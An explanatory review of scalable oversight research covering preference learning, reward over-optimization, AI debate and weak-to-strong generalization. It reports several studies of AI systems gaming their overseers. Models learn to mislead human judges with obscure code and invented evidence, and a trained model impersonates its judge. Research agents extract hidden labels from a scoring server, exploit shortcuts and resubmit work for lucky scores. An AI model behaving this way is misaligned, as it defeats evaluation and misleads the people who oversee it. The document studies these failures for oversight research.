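A dispatcher who cannot drive can still rank demonstrations, but these only show trips that couriers have already made. Preference learning usually asks people to compare the system's own outputs while it trains, so the dispatcher could favour a trip that no courier has managed.

*AI safety via debate* (2018) relates preference learning to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Solving a large sudoku may take hours, but checking a completed grid takes a minute. Likewise, a system can learn to do things its judge cannot, provided the judge can tell whether the result is good. This argument is weaker for medical advice or a research plan, where a wrong answer can look as good as a right one.

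### From comparisons to a reward

Most preference learning works as T-REX does. A neural network learns rewards from comparisons, and the system then trains on those rewards. The Bradley–Terry model links rewards to choices. Under this model, a judge prefers one output to another 73 per cent of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 90 per cent of the time if it is higher by 2.2. Adding the same amount to every reward changes none of these predictions, so comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards.

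Under the model, a judge's mistakes count as evidence that the two outputs are close in value. If people pick the right diagnosis over a wrong one only half the time, the best-fitting rewards for the two are equal, however much the difference matters to the patient.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues first showed that this approach works with deep neural networks. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of human work, or less than four seconds each, and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

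### What the comparisons have to cover

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a representative guarantee for a system that learns from a fixed set of N comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V(comparator) − V(learner) ≤ C × κ × √(c × log(M/δ) / N),

where c is a fixed constant. The other terms are as follows:

- C measures coverage. It is large if some candidate reward agrees with the true one on the recorded comparisons but badly underrates the comparator.
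- κ measures how little a comparison reveals when one output is much better than the other.
- M is roughly the number of distinguishable rewards that the learner has to choose between.

Doubling C quadruples the number of comparisons the learner needs for the same error. The effect of κ can be larger. Widening the range of rewards from 0–2 to 0–5 raises κ from about 9.5 to about 150, and the learner then needs about 250 times as many comparisons. This is because when a judge already prefers one output 99 times in 100, it takes a great many comparisons to tell a large difference in reward from an even larger one.

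The theorem assumes that the judge's choices follow Bradley–Terry or another known curve, and that the true reward is one of the candidates. It also assumes that the learner knows the effects of its actions. Zhan and colleagues give a second version, with an extra error term, for learners that have to estimate those effects.

Their algorithm keeps every reward that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case lead over a reference policy across these rewards. This resembles Syed and Schapire's game, except that the recorded comparisons limit which rewards the adversary can choose. If the reference policy produced one side of the comparisons, C is zero when the learner is compared with that policy, so the learner does at least as well as the behaviour in its data.

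*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) justifies planning for the least favourable reward by splitting the learner's shortfall into two errors: how much the learned reward underrates the comparator's outputs, and how much it overrates the learner's own. Good coverage of the comparator limits the underrating. The overrating is harder to limit because training favours outputs with the highest learned reward, including those whose reward is high by mistake. A pessimistic learner limits it by using estimates low enough that they rarely overrate any output.

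Suppose the dispatcher has compared the ring road with other routes hundreds of times, and the road's estimated reward is 8, give or take 0.5. A tunnel route appears in only three comparisons, and its estimate is 9, give or take 4. A learner that chooses the highest estimate takes the tunnel, which may be worth only 5. A pessimistic learner compares the lower limits, 7.5 and 5, and takes the ring road, even if the tunnel is in fact excellent. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, a pessimistic learner can do nearly as well as any option that the data cover well. Its shortfall against an option is at most the width of that option's interval, which is one unit for the ring road and eight for the tunnel.

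Every algorithm needs coverage. Zhan and colleagues construct tasks in which the data cover every individual step that the best policy takes, yet the expected shortfall stays above a fixed amount however many comparisons the learner has. The judge compares whole sequences, so the data must contain sequences like the comparator's, and these can be extremely rare. If the comparator is twice as likely as the data to take each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to produce all 20. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a bound that requires coverage only of individual steps, but it adds conditions on how clearly preferences reveal the total reward.

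For a system that outperforms people, the relevant comparators produce outputs that no person has produced, so old data are unlikely to cover those outputs. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) concludes that the coverage term "probably explodes in realistic scenarios" and recommends collecting new comparisons during training. Collecting them solves the coverage problem if people can judge the new outputs.

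### Better according to this judge

The comparator in Zhan and colleagues' theorem can be any policy that the comparisons cover, not just the demonstrator. It can even be far better than any person, which is an advance on guarantees of matching the demonstrator. But the "true" reward in the theorem is whatever reward explains the judge's choices, so "better" means "preferred by this judge". If a judge reliably prefers confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, the theorem still holds, but the system it guarantees will favor confident wrong answers too.

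A judge who seems good can still pick the wrong system. Suppose 80 per cent of a system's tasks are routine and 20 per cent are hard. The judge marks each answer right or wrong, and is correct 90 per cent of the time on routine tasks and 50 per cent on hard ones. The judge's overall accuracy is 82 per cent, which would probably pass a quality check. The table shows how often this judge would approve the answers of three systems.

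| System | Routine tasks right | Hard tasks right | All tasks right | Judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 0% | 80% | 82% |
| Y | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Z | 95% | 100% | 96% | 78.8% |

The judge cannot tell X from Y, although X fails every hard task and Y makes no mistakes. Training on this judge's approval would favour X over Z, even though Z is right 16 percentage points more often. More judgments wouldn't help, because they would only measure the 50 per cent more precisely. Once every candidate gets the routine tasks right, they differ only on the hard ones, where the judge is guessing.

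A system may also be able to make its answers harder to judge. This judge approves a clearly written wrong answer to a routine task 10 per cent of the time. If the system makes the answer so convoluted that the judge has to guess, approval rises to 50 per cent. Doing the same to a right answer would lower approval from 90 per cent to 50 per cent, so obscurity raises approval only when the answer is wrong.

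In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found a related effect in reward models trained on a standard set of human comparisons. Wu reversed 30 per cent of the labels. When the reversed pairs were those with the clearest difference, the models still gave preferred answers noticeably higher rewards, but when they were the closest pairs, the gap in rewards nearly disappeared. Reversing labels is more harmful than guessing, so this result overstates the harm from a judge who performs at chance. But such errors are easy to miss, since reversing a random 10 per cent of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

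Wu also asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In a fifth of cases, the page that asked for the explanation showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. The participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. A preference that someone will defend in either direction is weak evidence about which answer is better, though the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

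### Answers that persuade

Judges often see only part of what they are judging. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. In a pilot, such students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers trained a small model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the share of its programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although correctness barely improved, and the students' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. The model had learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the students' tests but failed others.

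In a second task, people had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. Training with one of the two reward models raised the share of its wrong answers that people approved from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. Wen and colleagues never asked the models to mislead anyone. More time would have helped these judges, but a judge of superhuman work may also lack the knowledge to assess it.

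Reward over-optimization occurs when training continues to raise the learned reward after true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between learned reward and true quality grows predictably with the amount of optimization. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two make up 98 per cent of a model's output and have true quality scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The third makes up the remaining 2 per cent and scores only 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that the learned reward overvalues. The learned reward looks sound on the model's ordinary output because it ranks the two common answers correctly. But a policy that simply maximizes it will always give the third answer, which lowers average quality from 0.74 to 0.4.

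In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school arithmetic problems. The reward came from another language model, the judge, which saw each solution but not the correct answer. Across 12 pairings of trained model and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points, while the judge's approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In the worst case, approval rose from 62 to 100 per cent while accuracy fell from 33 to 2 per cent. One solution that a judge accepted gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

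Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong at the start generally remained more reliable, but even the best eventually accepted about half of the wrong answers. As a control, Wang rewarded correct answers directly. The larger model then gained 5.4 points, so its lack of progress in the main experiment was due to the judge. The smaller model did not measurably improve even with correct rewards, so its results are weaker evidence about the judge.

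Developers can slow over-optimization by collecting new judgments during training, though the survey reports that each round helps less than the last. They can also audit the learned reward against known correct scores. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) finds that frequent audits reduce the reward a model receives that isn't justified by real quality. But an audit requires someone who knows the correct score, and there may be no such person when a system outperforms its judges.

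### What debate theorems guarantee

AI systems can help human judges. Bowman and colleagues' chat experiment showed that a person with an unreliable assistant can do better than either alone. The most developed proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. A debater that finds a flaw in a long argument can point to the step that contains it, so the judge only has to check that step.

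*AI safety via debate* (2018) proves that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that if a circuit of a million logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most about 23 bits of a suitable debate. The 2018 paper calls its complexity results only analogies and does not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

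Real debaters cannot find every flaw. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard sub-claims, at least one of them false, so that the opponent knows the argument is wrong but cannot find where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having one debater, Alice, supply the sub-claims and the other, Bob, estimate the probability that each is true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is too high or too low, and Bob wins if neither of them can locate a flaw.

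They prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with computing effort comparable to hers. An honest Alice can always win if she has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. (They had to redefine stability after finding an error in an earlier version of the proof.)

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, improve on this with a protocol that works on every individual question, not just on average, and in which honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In their example, everyone agrees that a claim is true if most papers in a field support it. Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she must be misdescribing at least a sixth of them. Bob picks a paper at random from those she says are supportive,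 and his chance of catching a lie is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

After ten independent picks, the chance that he has missed every lie is less than 6 per cent.

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses even if she is right. Debate therefore rejects some true claims so that it can reliably reject false ones.

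Sub-claims may need sub-claims of their own. If there are d levels like the one with two-thirds support, the number of debates needed grows in proportion to 4^d, which is 64 for three levels. Checking every sub-claim, with 99 at each of three levels, would take about 970,000 judgments. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers to questions without any information about how they reach them.

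In all these theorems, the human's answers to the final, simple questions define the truth. Debate therefore produces something close to the verdict the judge would reach with enough time to check the whole argument. Suppose that, in the earlier example, debate turned every hard task into a routine question, which the judge answers with 90 per cent accuracy. Approval would then be 74 per cent for X, 90 per cent for Y and 86.8 per cent for Z, which ranks the three correctly. If the judge had to guess the answers to the final questions, debate would change nothing.

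Debaters also influence which questions reach the judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that skilled debaters may steer towards questions the judge gets wrong, so a judge who errs on one ordinary question in a hundred could err on most of the questions in a debate. The post proposes letting one debater overturn a limited share of the judge's answers, so that the other can win only with arguments that would survive that many errors. But the share has to be defined over a known distribution of questions, and the distribution on which people are reliable may not be the one that debates produce. The institute regards systematic human error as a weak point in its own safety argument, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025).

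### Trials with people and weaker models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and related methods with 507 people. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, then chose again after reading arguments by the language model Claude Opus 4.5. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the subject. When two copies of the model debated, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single copy argued for one statement, which could be the false one, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

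The improvement is real but modest, since guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, when groups voted and each vote was weighted by the voter's confidence. Discussing the debate in a group brought no further improvement.

AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. With no beliefs planted in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3 to 47.5. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They paired stronger and weaker models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. In those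 three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer could test whether it is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks its claims.

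Some judges make mistakes even when a debater gives them accurate help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about logic problems in which its strongest judge chose wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tries to make the judge's task easier by having the AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9 per cent on average.

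A judge that is accurate on a fixed set of debates may still fail when it is used to train a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model, Flash Lite, as judge. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself. When the judge alone provided the reward, the trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

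Kenton and colleagues then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near there. Training with an answer key reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap. They consider the stability more important than the extra two points, because without an answer key a developer could not tell when to stop training.

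The experiment is also evidence against relying on comparisons alone. The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, as Bradley–Terry training requires, than when it marked one solution at a time. Debate needed restrictions too. In early runs with no word limit, the critic won nearly every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic began inventing quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge, though the solver wrote in capital letters and made accusations.

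## Weak-to-strong experiments and the ceiling they measure against

To find out how much a system can learn from a judge who has to guess on hard tasks, researchers need tasks where they know the right answers and the judge doesn't. Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, arranged this by putting a small language model in the judge's place:

1. Fine-tune the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of the data. Its predictions for the other half are the weak labels.
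2. Fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The student could learn to repeat the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would instead outperform the supervisor, because a large model has already learned a great deal from its pretraining text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor only needs to make clear which task it wants done, without teaching the model how to do it.

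They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. The PGR is 0 if the student does only as well as its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

### What the ceiling depends on

The ceiling is the score that one model reaches with one training method, which may be far below the best possible score. On a selection of language tasks, Burns and colleagues' large model averaged 82 per cent after fine-tuning on correct labels. It averaged 72 per cent when they left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its internal activations. If a supervisor scored 60 per cent and its student 70, the student's performance gap recovered (PGR) would be 0.83 against the 72 per cent ceiling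 and 0.45 against the 82 per cent ceiling.

The worse of two systems can also have the higher PGR. In an image recognition experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early neural network that classified 56.6 per cent of the images correctly. One student reached 60.7 per cent against a ceiling of 63.7, which gives a PGR of 0.58. A more capable student reached 64.2 per cent, but its ceiling was 74.9, so its PGR was 0.42.

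All three scores in the formula require correct labels. Without them, people can measure only how often the student and the supervisor agree. Suppose they agree on 85 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time. If the student is right whenever they disagree, it scores 75 per cent. If it is wrong whenever they disagree, it scores 45 per cent. With a ceiling of 80 per cent, the PGR is 0.75 in the first case and −0.75 in the second, and people couldn't tell from the agreement rate which case they were in. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that a student can outperform its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree, but only under certain assumptions.

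Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that correct labels will be unavailable for tasks people cannot evaluate, and they use such labels only for research and evaluation. But correct labels can easily influence training too. Their student models often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when true accuracy peaked raised the PGR on language tasks by about 0.15, but the researchers rejected this as a method because finding the peak requires correct labels.

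### Results in 2023

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Almost every student outperformed its supervisor, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | Most successful addition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
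| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps between supervisor and student | Intermediate models: large improvement for the biggest students |
| Preferences between chat answers | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the answers without the preferences: up by 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence loss rewards the student for keeping to its own confident predictions. Suppose the weak label gives a 30 per cent probability that an answer is correct, and the student is confident that it is. For the largest students, the training target is a quarter weak label and three-quarters student prediction, or 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The student then repeats far fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small.

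For chess, the researchers used the supervisor's puzzle labels to train a slightly larger model, then used that model's labels to train a larger one, and so on up to the student. In preliminary tests, this method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on chat preferences.

Results were poorest on chat preferences, the closest of the three tasks to how companies train assistants on human feedback. Burns and colleagues concluded that such training would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without new techniques.

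The chess experiments also show that PGR can be positive even when weak supervision makes a student worse. Some large students did worse after training on weak labels than the same model did without fine-tuning, but their PGR was positive because they still outperformed their supervisors.

### From 0.23 to 0.97

By April 2026, AI agents were doing this research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic study in which a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23.

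They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy worked in its own computing environment, shared findings and code with the others, and could submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Each started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, though they still achieved almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

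Several of the agents' methods use signs of a correct label that don't depend on the supervisor. One, with a PGR of 0.93, favours models whose preference stays the same when the two answers swap places. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong and relies more on the student's own predictions in those cases.

The researchers then applied two of the methods to mathematics and code, where the task was to decide whether a solution was correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods.

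| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tuned by people | 0.23 | Not reported separately | About half of 0.47 |
| Agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second-best | Not reported separately | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

The second method relies heavily on what the student predicts before any training, and those predictions were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

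A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, improved the score by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls the method in this trial the agents' "most effective", but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial did not test the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model knew because they asked it to choose between A and B immediately, without reasoning first. They also note that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

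### Learning from the score

The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On math questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On coding problems, agents ran the programs against tests, or worked out which language model had written each solution and which models were usually correct. These approaches needed neither the supervisor nor the student's knowledge. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and had the agents develop their methods on chat preferences because that task was harder to exploit.

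Agents could also extract correct labels from the scoring server. They changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the PGR went up or down, concentrating on the five test questions they were least sure about. They also trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the model with the highest test score and used it to train the next. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours.

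Even without cheating, the best of many test scores is likely to be too high. Suppose 150 methods all have a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and the researchers test each on 1,000 questions. The typical chance error is about 1.4 points, and if the errors are independent, the best method will score about 74 per cent. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, that method's apparent PGR is about 0.7, although its true PGR is 0.5. Testing that method on questions not used to choose it would remove this bias.

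Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Including questions from other sources in the test data was not enough protection, because some of the shortcuts in mathematics and code worked on those questions too. The 0.97 is therefore the best score from a long search on the same test data. The transfer to mathematics is better evidence that the leading method does something useful.

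Even with a fresh test set, the experiment would differ from the case it is meant to model. The agents' methods trained the student without correct labels, but the agents chose those methods by submitting predictions and seeing how they scored against correct labels. People supervising a system on work they cannot evaluate would have no such score. They could only use a method that had done well elsewhere and hope that it carried over, as happened with mathematics but largely did not in the production trial.

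### Distance to a perfect score

A follow-up in August 2026 used a different yardstick. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery of the user's opinions. For each benchmark they report

share closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model).

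A model that improves from 60 to 75 per cent closes 15/40 = 0.375 of this gap. The same 15-point gain gave a PGR of 0.75 when the supervisor scored 60 and the ceiling was 80. The formula behind the 0.375 includes no weak supervisor or ceiling model, so its results are not comparable with the 0.97.

The agents' overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. For example, closing 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.4 on another gives 0.6, and the score is zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported best results ranging from 0.26 for flattery to 0.96 for exploiting a flawed measure of success.

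This study had stronger protection against exploitation. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark for each behaviour secret. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers also used those benchmarks to choose which methods to test further, so they treated a separate set of simulated conversations as the final test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every behaviour in that test.

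The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven behaviours for which people submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. They confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In two-thirds of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score.

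Measuring against perfection removes the need to train a ceiling model, but someone still has to know what a perfect answer is. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much safety research has no such standard. Nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to judge how well laboratory results apply to the real situation. If agents train on human approval of those judgments, their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to behaviours that existing benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and the later title of their paper replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized".

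### How closely a small model resembles a person

The experiments are informative about human supervision only if a student learns from a person's labels roughly as it does from a small model's. One reason to doubt this is that people and small models make different mistakes. Burns and colleagues created several sets of weak labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between them. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training, much as voting cancels the random errors of weak chess players, but when the errors were all on the longest questions, students quickly learned to reproduce them.

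Human errors on hard tasks are often systematic, as the trials with human judges showed, so results with a small model could be too optimistic. Burns and colleagues propose checking this by having schoolchildren supervise the strongest available models. They also tried to avoid wrong labels by training models only on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without fine-tuning.

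The mismatch matters less if AI systems supervise their own successors, because then the weaker model is the real supervisor. Chen and colleagues tried something close to this by having Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, though it was scored on the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems with shared training data are likely to make related mistakes, so a supervising model may fail to notice its successor's.

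### A student that already knows the answer

Many of the language tasks in the 2023 experiments involve questions that people discuss online, so the student may have seen the answers in pretraining. Knowledge that no one has written down might be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues raise this objection and respond with the image experiment. Its students were pretrained on images without labels, so they had no examples of people doing the classification task, but they recovered about half of the gap. This shows that weak labels can draw out knowledge that was never stated in a model's pretraining data. However, people can easily say what is in a photograph, and the result may not extend to questions that no one can answer.

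Later work suggests that on some tasks the student hardly needs a supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model labels the data itself by searching for a set of labels in which each is easy to predict from the others. Training on these labels matched training on correct ones for school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions, and beat training on paid workers' labels for judging which answers are more helpful. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) combine the student's labels with the weak supervisor's. They train a classifier to recognise questions the student can already answer and use the student's own labels for those, which avoids some harmful weak labels.

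These results support Burns and colleagues' view that supervision can work by drawing out existing knowledge. They also make a high PGR harder to interpret, since it may reflect how much the student already knew more than how well it learned from a poor teacher. A model that labels its own data can also learn the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods of this kind, and methods that train on easy questions, on data containing some feature more prominent than truth, and all of them performed worse. Combining several predictors helped with some features but did not solve the problem, and without correct labels such a failure could go unnoticed.

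### A student that predicts its supervisor

A student that fits the weak labels perfectly reproduces every error in them and recovers none of the performance gap (a PGR of zero). EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, explains that a student can predict its training labels better by learning the supervisor's inaccuracies as well as the task. In the 2023 experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, which looks reassuring. But those students had no particular practice at predicting small language models, whereas a model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice at predicting people.

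Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's opinion and asked for the student's. The student could match the weak labels by copying that opinion. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. A real student would have to infer its supervisor's opinion, so the test exaggerates the danger, but it shows that the gains depended on the supervisor being hard to imitate.

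Newer methods try to remove the errors before the student learns them. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that discarding doubtful labels can leave the student with poorer questions and weaker results on hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both labels and questions, and reaches a PGR of up to 1 for some models in mathematics. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses a language model supervisor's internal activations to train a network that predicts whether each weak label is correct, and keeps only the labels that pass this check. Human labels come without such activations, so a developer would need another way to tell when the person is wrong.

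## What weak-to-strong theorems guarantee

A student can outperform its supervisor only where the two disagree, but disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. Theorists have worked out conditions under which the student's departures from the supervisor's labels must be improvements on average, and how large those improvements must be.

### The misfit theorem

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) consider students that predict a number, such as how many minutes a trip will take. A predictor's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. Their theorem is

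student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The supervisor can be wrong in any way at all, but the theorem makes some assumptions about the student:

- The functions it can learn form a convex class, so any mixture of two of them is also in the class. This is true when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network, a common way to adapt a pretrained model.
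- The true function is in the class.
- Training finds the function in the class that is closest to the supervisor's labels.

For the proof, write f for the truth, w for the supervisor's labels, s for the student's predictions and E for the average over inputs. Since w − f = (w − s) + (s − f),

E(w − f)² = E(w − s)² + E(s − f)² + 2E[(w − s)(s − f)].

The left-hand side is the supervisor's error, and the first two terms on the right are the misfit and the student's error. The theorem therefore holds if the last term is not negative. Now move the student a small fraction t of the way towards the truth. Because the class is convex, the new function is still in it, so it cannot be closer to the labels than s was. Its squared distance from the labels exceeds the student's by

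2t E[(w − s)(s − f)] + t² E(s − f)²,

which therefore cannot be negative. When t is tiny, the t² part is negligible beside the other, so E[(w − s)(s − f)] cannot be negative either.

The argument rests on Pythagoras's theorem. The student's class can be drawn as a straight line, with the truth at a point on it and the supervisor at a point off it. The student is the point on the line nearest to the supervisor, so the segment joining student and supervisor meets the line at a right angle. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth, 0.30, therefore equals the sum of the other two squared distances, 0.12 + 0.18. If the nearest point is an end of the line, the angle can be wider than a right angle, and the student is then closer to the truth than the bound requires.

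A developer can measure the misfit without any correct answers. If the assumptions hold, the developer can therefore know that a student's error is at least 0.12 lower than its supervisor's, even on tasks that nobody can mark. The developer still won't know how good the student is. If the supervisor's error were 3.00, the student's error could be as high as 2.88 with the same misfit.

### From numbers to categories

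*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to classification, where a model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Researchers usually score such models by cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. The Pythagorean argument also works for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The student's cross-entropy is then at most the supervisor's cross-entropy minus the misfit, measured as KL divergence.

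The guarantee requires the student to be trained with KL divergence in the reverse of the usual direction, and the two directions give different values. Suppose the supervisor gives one of two possible answers a probability of 99 per cent and the student gives it 50. The divergence is 0.64 in the usual direction and 1.61 in the direction the theorem requires. In the theorem's direction, the student is penalised more for giving weight to an answer that its supervisor considers nearly impossible.

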